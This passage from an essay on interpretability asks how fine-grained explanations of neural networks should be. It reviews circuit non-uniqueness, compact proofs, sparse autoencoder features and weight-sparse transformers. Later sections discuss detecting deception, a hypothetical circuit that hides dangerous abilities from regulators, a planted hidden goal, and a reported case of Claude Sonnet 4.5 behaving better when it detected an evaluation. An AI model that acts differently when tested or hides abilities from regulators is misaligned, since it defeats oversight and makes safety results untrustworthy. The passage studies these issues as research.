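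In a much smaller network that compared pairs of inputs, the intermediate results seemed harder to find in the third layer than in earlier layers when linear maps were used. This difference disappeared with nonlinear maps.

Testing the map on names absent from its training data is a partial safeguard. The match was poor when the test sentences used such names, which suggests that the map had memorized cases. Sutter and colleagues think this kind of generalization should be crucial in such studies. They lean towards the linear results for their language model but admit they cannot formally justify this.

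An explanation that consists of a one-variable algorithm and a nonlinear map like theirs is not simple, because the map is itself a neural network and contains most of the detail. A ranking of explanations by MDBr must therefore include the detail in the map as well as the algorithm, or limit in advance which maps are allowed, though they do not draw this conclusion. Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons required a similar limit on how to divide a cell.

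### 45,000 readings of one small network

Restricting the maps may still leave more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could build XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, or check separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is 1.

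They first looked for circuits by running each possible part of the network on its own to see whether it still computed XOR. They found 85 parts that did so perfectly. The neurons in each part could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

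Méloux and colleagues found that the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

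Some of these explanations may be compatible. If a network computes the same thing twice, two circuits can each be sufficient, and both descriptions are true. Other conflicts may come from describing the neurons too coarsely. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if "on" means above 0.3, but an AND gate if it means above 0.7. Reporting all three activity levels would resolve the conflict, so a relevant detail improves the explanation here, as MDBr implies.

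The counts are also a problem for MDBr, although Méloux and colleagues do not mention it. If thousands of incompatible accounts pass every test in use, researchers can't tell which of them describes the Salmon-complete mechanism, so they have no standard for judging the others. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that there are many incompatible explanations. They suggest that any explanation that does the job may be good enough for someone who wants only to predict or control a network. For those who want a unique explanation, they recommend stricter tests, such as requiring a causal reason for each component left out. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

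### What a short proof gives up

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to measure what is lost when an explanation leaves out details. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used for language models, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has about 8,300 weights, and their average accuracy is 99.92 per cent.

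The explanation of how these networks work is short. Each uses a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the input. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

Gross and colleagues turned explanations into proofs that a model's accuracy is at least some figure. They devised 102 proof strategies and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it:

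- The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. It takes about 140 trillion operations and guarantees the full 99.92 per cent.
- A second proof splits the model into three paths and shows that inputs with at most three distinct numbers cover the rest. It takes about 34 million operations and guarantees 95.3 per cent.
- The best of the shortest proofs draws on the whole explanation. It takes about 2 million operations and guarantees 70.2 per cent.

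Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism. They measured understanding by counting the free values that someone would still have to fill in by observation. This count fell from about a billion for brute force to about 8,000 for the shortest proofs. Among proofs of similar length, those whose simplifications fitted a particular model better gave stronger guarantees.

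The brute-force proof treats the model as a black box. It contains every fact about the model's behaviour but none about its mechanism, so it is not a case of mechanistic detail and does not support MDB. The shortest proofs are more informative about the dispute. They replace small, unstructured parts of the computation with worst-case estimates, which together greatly weaken the guarantee. Those parts are therefore relevant details for a guarantee, and MDBr correctly implies that including them would help.

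Many details seem not to matter for explaining how the model finds the largest number. When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on a number's position in the list, average accuracy barely changed, from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent. A proof still has to establish that this part does no harm. Answering "Why does the model output 50 rather than 40?" therefore requires a different amount of detail about the same 8,300 weights than answering "How can anyone be sure that it will nearly always be right?" Applying this to MDBr is an inference from their results.

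*Compact Proofs* deals only with a toy task, and its method works poorly when errors compound from one part of a model to the next. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity together, and cites further work on it by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

### Does "Einstein" have parts?

Researchers usually describe large language models in terms of features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The features depend on the size of the dictionary, which is chosen by whoever trains the SAE. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported a feature that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary it split into three features, one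 for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of features with no smaller parts. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and then moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. A feature added new information if it helped the smaller SAE reproduce the model's activity more accurately, and duplicated existing information if accuracy fell.

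They found both. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the dictionary of 768. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete. Reconstruction error kept falling up to the largest size, though each doubling reduced it by less.

Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the features of a 49,152-feature dictionary to look for smaller parts within them. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. But the breakdown is far from complete, because the parts account for only about 55 per cent of the variance in the original features.

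Such compounds appear because SAE training rewards using few features at once. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, can describe any coloured shape using two active features, such as "blue" and "square", while a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one. A large dictionary therefore tends to fill up with features like "blue square".

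The larger dictionary contains no information about blue squares that the smaller one could not express. Leask and colleagues do not discuss MDB, but if each feature counts as a detail, MDB would always favour the larger dictionary, and their results count against it. MDBr fits the "make sure" feature well, because that feature adds information and would improve an explanation of any behaviour that depends on the phrase. But MDBr gives no rule for deciding whether "blue square" is one relevant detail or two. The problem of counting details seemed abstract in the examples of ion channels and atoms, but it arises in interpretability whenever someone chooses a dictionary size.

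Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that feature splitting looks like a defect only if we assume that a network has one true decomposition. Splitting could instead mean that several decompositions are accurate at different levels of detail. This reply works for the base64 feature and the three features it splits into, which describe the same thing in less and more detail. It is less convincing for features that change even when the level of detail stays the same.

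### What comes back after retraining

Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different features because they started from different random values. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and differing only in their starting values. About 52 per cent of features had a close match in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent had one in 5 per cent or fewer.

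Individual features in the unstable tenth did not recur, but the subspace they covered, the set of all their combinations, largely did. Similarly, two surveyors could map the same field using different axes, one taking north and east, the other north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 recurred almost every time, but those in the plane had a match in only about a quarter of runs.

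In GPT-2, by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features span roughly 60 per cent as many dimensions as the whole space. This "lower-rank" subspace is therefore still very large, and its reappearance is less striking than a plane's would be. They also caution that some of the instability may have other causes. The unstable features matter less than the stable ones. They respond mostly to surface patterns such as fragments of words, and removing them did little harm to the model's predictions, even when four times as many unstable features were removed as stable ones.

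So the coarser description is more stable for about a tenth of the features, and the fine description is already stable for half of all features. If an individual feature depends on the SAE's starting values, naming it adds a detail about the measuring instrument rather than the language model. Such a detail need not count under MDB or MDBr, because both concern details of the mechanism. This is again an inference, but researchers can check for this dependence by retraining the SAE from different starting values and seeing which features reappear.

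In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite 2024 studies by Tigges and colleagues and by Merullo and colleagues as evidence that algorithms stay fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the circuit components that carry them out change. Hu and colleagues infer that a network's stable organization may lie at a higher level than the one researchers first examined.

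Stability alone cannot make a description explanatory. A great many language models predict the next word, for example, but that description reveals almost nothing about how they do it. However, a list of one model's components is irrelevant to explaining why models of different sizes all solve a task in the same way. MDB wrongly implies that adding the list would improve the explanation, while MDBr does not. Explaining why one model stopped solving the task after someone removed one of its attention heads, on the other hand, requires describing what that head was doing.

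## How fine-grained should explanations of neural networks be?

Interpretability researchers have to choose a level of description, even when they know that their results depend on it. Some want to trace every working part of a computation, down to single weights. Others prefer to describe large patterns, or whatever helps with a practical task. Several philosophers deny that any one level is right for every purpose.

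### Gaps are not the same as coarseness

Arguments for more detail often start from gaps in existing explanations. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that many studies find a component that affects a model's behaviour but don't explain what the component does. Citing Craver, they warn that incomplete accounts of mechanisms can give a false sense of understanding. For example, researchers located the layers of a GPT model that carry a given fact, but a later study found that knowing the location did not tell them how to edit the fact effectively. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the earlier work misdescribed what those layers do, because it never described the steps from prompt to answer.

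Filling gaps in an explanation need not mean describing smaller parts. In simplified form, Vilas and colleagues' own proposal for how a model completes "The capital of France is" has three steps. The model raises the scores of words associated with France, raises the scores of words associated with capitals, and then adds the scores and picks the highest. If "Paris" gets 3 points from France and 2 from capitals, its total of 5 beats "wine", which gets 3 from France only, and "Rome", which gets 2 from capitals only. This account mentions no neurons or weights, but it has no missing steps. Vilas and colleagues accept explanations that ignore lower-level detail, and even sketches with gaps, as long as fuller explanations can be expected later. Their warning is therefore a reason to make an explanation complete at its chosen level, not to describe the finest level available.

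In the 2025 essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues that interpretability should aim for full understanding. As Barez and colleagues summarize this position, partial understanding cannot guarantee that future systems are safe, because the unexplained part could contain a hidden failure or a deceptive process. Gao concedes that current tools fall far short of this goal, and proposes starting with loose tests and tightening them as methods improve.

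### Twelve nodes and nine edges

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the finest level of detail readable by changing the networks. They argued that circuits built from learned features hide computations that researchers only partly understand, and so may reflect the researchers' choice of features as well as the model. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

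They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task with everything outside it fixed at its average activity. They usually required a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

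One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes, each a single neuron or channel, and 9 edges, each a single weight. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the quotation is due to end, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

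A circuit for closing Python lists, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, shows how such detail can be useful. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far to determine whether the list needs one closing bracket or two. In simplified numbers, two opening brackets among ten pieces of text give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates a nested list from a flat one. But two among twenty give only 0.1, so the model should mistake a longer nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that it does, and that longer lists cause the same error in dense models of similar ability. By Craver's measure this is a good explanation, because it lets researchers answer a new what-if question, namely what happens when the list gets longer.

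These circuits are complete only in a limited sense. Gao and colleagues chose the three they interpreted by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day. They could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by adding edges, so its boundary depends on the accuracy they demand. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9 of them, and the other 32 presumably matter for something else.

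A bigger limitation is that these are not the networks people use. Weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Keeping the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights also remains difficult. The researchers report preliminary success in training a sparse model to mirror an existing dense one, which could eventually help explain the networks people do use.

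A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. In a dense model, the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits. A single weight may therefore be a good unit of explanation in one network but a poor one in another, even when both do the same task.

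### Starting from the top

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against building explanations up from small parts and accuse the field of reductionism. Williams and colleagues reject the charge, replying that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, as a firing nerve cell contains ion channels, and that a mechanist need not consider the smaller ones more important or more real. Their reply shows that mechanistic explanation need not be reductionist, but it doesn't show that starting from the smallest parts is a good way to find explanations.

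Vilas and colleagues describe efforts in neuroscience to map the brain's connections in full detail, in the hope that this would explain cognition. Critics judged that these efforts delivered less than they promised, partly because neural circuits rarely match cognitive operations one to one. Researchers also could not explore everything, so they had to choose which parts and behaviours to study, and these choices relied on assumptions about the higher level. This precedent may not hold for artificial networks, which are much easier to experiment on. For example, studying single weights in the list-closing circuit led to a correct prediction about behaviour.

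In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) look for coarse laws about how networks learn, such as those relating a model's performance to its size. They compare a theory of everything in a network to a map as large as the world, and want a theory that "sacrifices detail in favor of insight". Their theory concerns training and aggregate statistics, and aims to predict average cases rather than give guarantees about the worst, so it doesn't compete with a circuit as an explanation of one particular answer. They expect it to complement mechanistic interpretability as physics complements biology.

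Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind think the right level of detail depends on the practical task. In Barez and colleagues' summary of their 2025 position, researchers should choose tasks that they can test on today's models and that should help make future ones safe, then use whatever works, even if it ignores the model's internals. In one such task, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and teams who did not know the goal tried to discover it with different techniques. Researchers can then recognize an unsuitable level of detail because the technique fails at the task. However, a technique that finds a planted goal may still miss one that arose by itself, which is the kind of failure that advocates of full reverse engineering fear.

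### What could settle the level?

Rabiza (2026) argues in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that mechanism sketches are enough to explain AI systems. The details Rabiza would leave out are mainly about physical implementation, such as the voltages in a chip, which matter only in special cases like running a large model on a phone. Levy would call leaving them out abstraction, since the explanation does not need them. But this does little to settle how fine-grained explanations should be, because even an explanation in terms of single weights is a level above the hardware.

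For Rabiza, the right level of detail within the network depends on the audience. Developers who need to find an error may want low-level detail, while users may want a simple overview. One example is work at OpenAI by Cammarata and colleagues (2021), who traced how an image classifier detects curves and then copied the design by setting the weights of a blank network by hand. The handmade detectors closely resembled the trained ones, which is strong evidence that the account left out little that matters for detecting curves. But the account covered only one family of ten neurons in a model with more than five million weights.

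Williams and colleagues deny that a network has one true decomposition. They hold that the best level of detail depends on whether researchers want to control outputs, understand generalization or detect deception, though they would still judge each decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention. Hu and colleagues turn this choice into a procedure by treating the level as a hypothesis. Researchers first specify the behaviour, then propose a level and test it against neighbouring ones. For example, if a single neuron seems responsible for the behaviour, they can check whether the rest of the population carries the same information.

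Whether an explanation should describe individual units can depend on the case. Hu and colleagues cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode the task from the population after excluding the neurons selective for it. They also cite work by David Bau and colleagues, who found single units in artificial networks that matched recognizable concepts and changed the network's behaviour when altered. Such experiments can rule out a bad level of detail for explaining a given behaviour, but they cannot determine which behaviour most needs explaining.

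*Evaluating Explanations*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, in effect puts a price on detail. It weighs accuracy against simplicity and other virtues, and one of its measures subtracts an explanation's complexity from the logarithm of the probability that the explanation gives to the observations:

hv(E) = log P(x | E) − k(E)

Here E is the explanation, x the observations and k the complexity. An explanation is "hard to vary" if no small edit raises this score. If both terms are in bits, a detail that adds 10 bits of complexity is worth including only if it makes the observations more than 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable.

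MDBr does not penalize relevant details, so it can rank the same pair of explanations differently from a standard that favors simplicity. The two standards have different purposes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value simplicity as a sign that an explanation is true, whereas Craver and Kaplan ask how much a model explains if its details accurately describe the mechanism. A researcher who cannot tell which of thousands of candidate circuits is real needs the first kind of standard before the second is useful.

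Measuring in bits also helps with counting details, since MDBr doesn't define how to count them. Naming one feature in a dictionary of 1,024 takes 10 bits, and naming one in a dictionary of about a million takes 20. One feature from the large dictionary therefore takes as many bits to name as two from the small one, although counting features would make the description look half as long. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring sparse autoencoders by description length instead of feature count avoided unwanted feature splitting and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size. They still consider the right definition of simplicity an open question.

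The philosophers' debate has barely reached this literature. Vilas and colleagues, Rabiza, and Williams and colleagues cite earlier work by Craver, but not *Are More Details Better?*. Hu and colleagues cite nothing by Craver.

### Two questions about one model

None of these works applies MDBr to a neural network, so the following comparison of two questions about the same language model is an inference from Craver and Kaplan's definitions.

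MDBr requires questions of the form "Why did the model give this answer rather than that one?" The tasks for the weight-sparse models fit this form because each allows only two answers. If the question is why the model produced a double rather than a single quotation mark, the 12 nodes and 9 edges include nearly everything relevant. Small changes to many other weights would shift the model's probabilities slightly but would not change which answer it gives. If the question is instead why the model closed the quotation rather than continuing it, other parts become relevant, because the model also has to detect that the quotation is over.

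"Is there any input on which the model would deceive its users?" is not a why-question, and how much detail we need to answer it depends on what the answer is. If the answer is yes, one example is enough, and why the model deceives users on that input is a question of the first kind. Researchers may find the example by studying a small circuit, as they found lists that the model gets wrong by studying the averaging circuit.

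If the answer is no, the question is why the model never deceives its users, rather than deceiving them on some input. A part is now relevant if changing it could make the model deceive someone on at least one input. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Few parts can be safely ruled out as irrelevant to all of these prompts, so by MDBr nearly every part may belong in the explanation.

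A coarse fact can sometimes explain why something never happens. A house with no gas supply cannot have a gas leak, whatever the state of its pipes. If a model had no way of representing what its users believe, that might explain why it never sets out to deceive them, and most finer facts would be conditionally irrelevant. This explanation would be short, but verifying it would take long, because someone would have to check that no part of the network represents users' beliefs in an unfamiliar form. Gross and colleagues' proofs had the same problem with parts of the model that did nothing useful. The argument for full reverse engineering is therefore stronger as a claim about what evidence a guarantee requires than about what makes an explanation good.

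The second question also depends on what counts as deception. Williams and colleagues report that philosophers usually define it as intentionally causing a false belief, and that it is highly controversial whether language models have intentions. On a looser definition, any output that persistently misleads users would count. They also imagine three circuits that withhold information: one hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another protects home addresses, and a third withholds a diagnosis and sends a patient with chest pain to emergency care. Most people would want to remove only the first. Until researchers decide which of these they are looking for, they cannot use MDBr to determine which details are relevant.

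Barez and colleagues arrive at a similar division without using MDBr. They recommend full reverse engineering for guaranteeing in the long term that a model has no harmful behaviour, and the task-driven approach for immediate safety measures. They also rate full reverse engineering as harder to scale up, so the detail needed for a long-term guarantee is also the hardest for researchers to provide.

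### One direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's 2025 study of its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 used much coarser internal evidence. According to Barez and colleagues, the model changed its behaviour when it detected signs of an evaluation, which made safety test results harder to interpret. Researchers found a steering vector, a pattern of activity they could add or subtract to shift the model's behaviour. They used it to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, then examined how the model behaved.

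A steering vector is a single direction in the model's activity. It does not identify the circuit that detects a test, or the weights involved, and Barez and colleagues note that the study does not fully explain the mechanism. But it suits a question of the first kind, which here is why the model behaved well in this test rather than badly. If good behaviour disappears when researchers suppress the model's awareness of being tested, that awareness was probably relevant. By MDBr, adding the circuit that produces the awareness would improve the explanation, but an assessor who only wants to know whether to trust the test result could manage without it.

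The steered model may not behave exactly as the original model would if it failed to notice the test. Hu and colleagues warn that the effect of an intervention also depends on how the rest of the system responds. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. Steering can make each test more informative, but it cannot rule out deception on inputs that nobody has tested.
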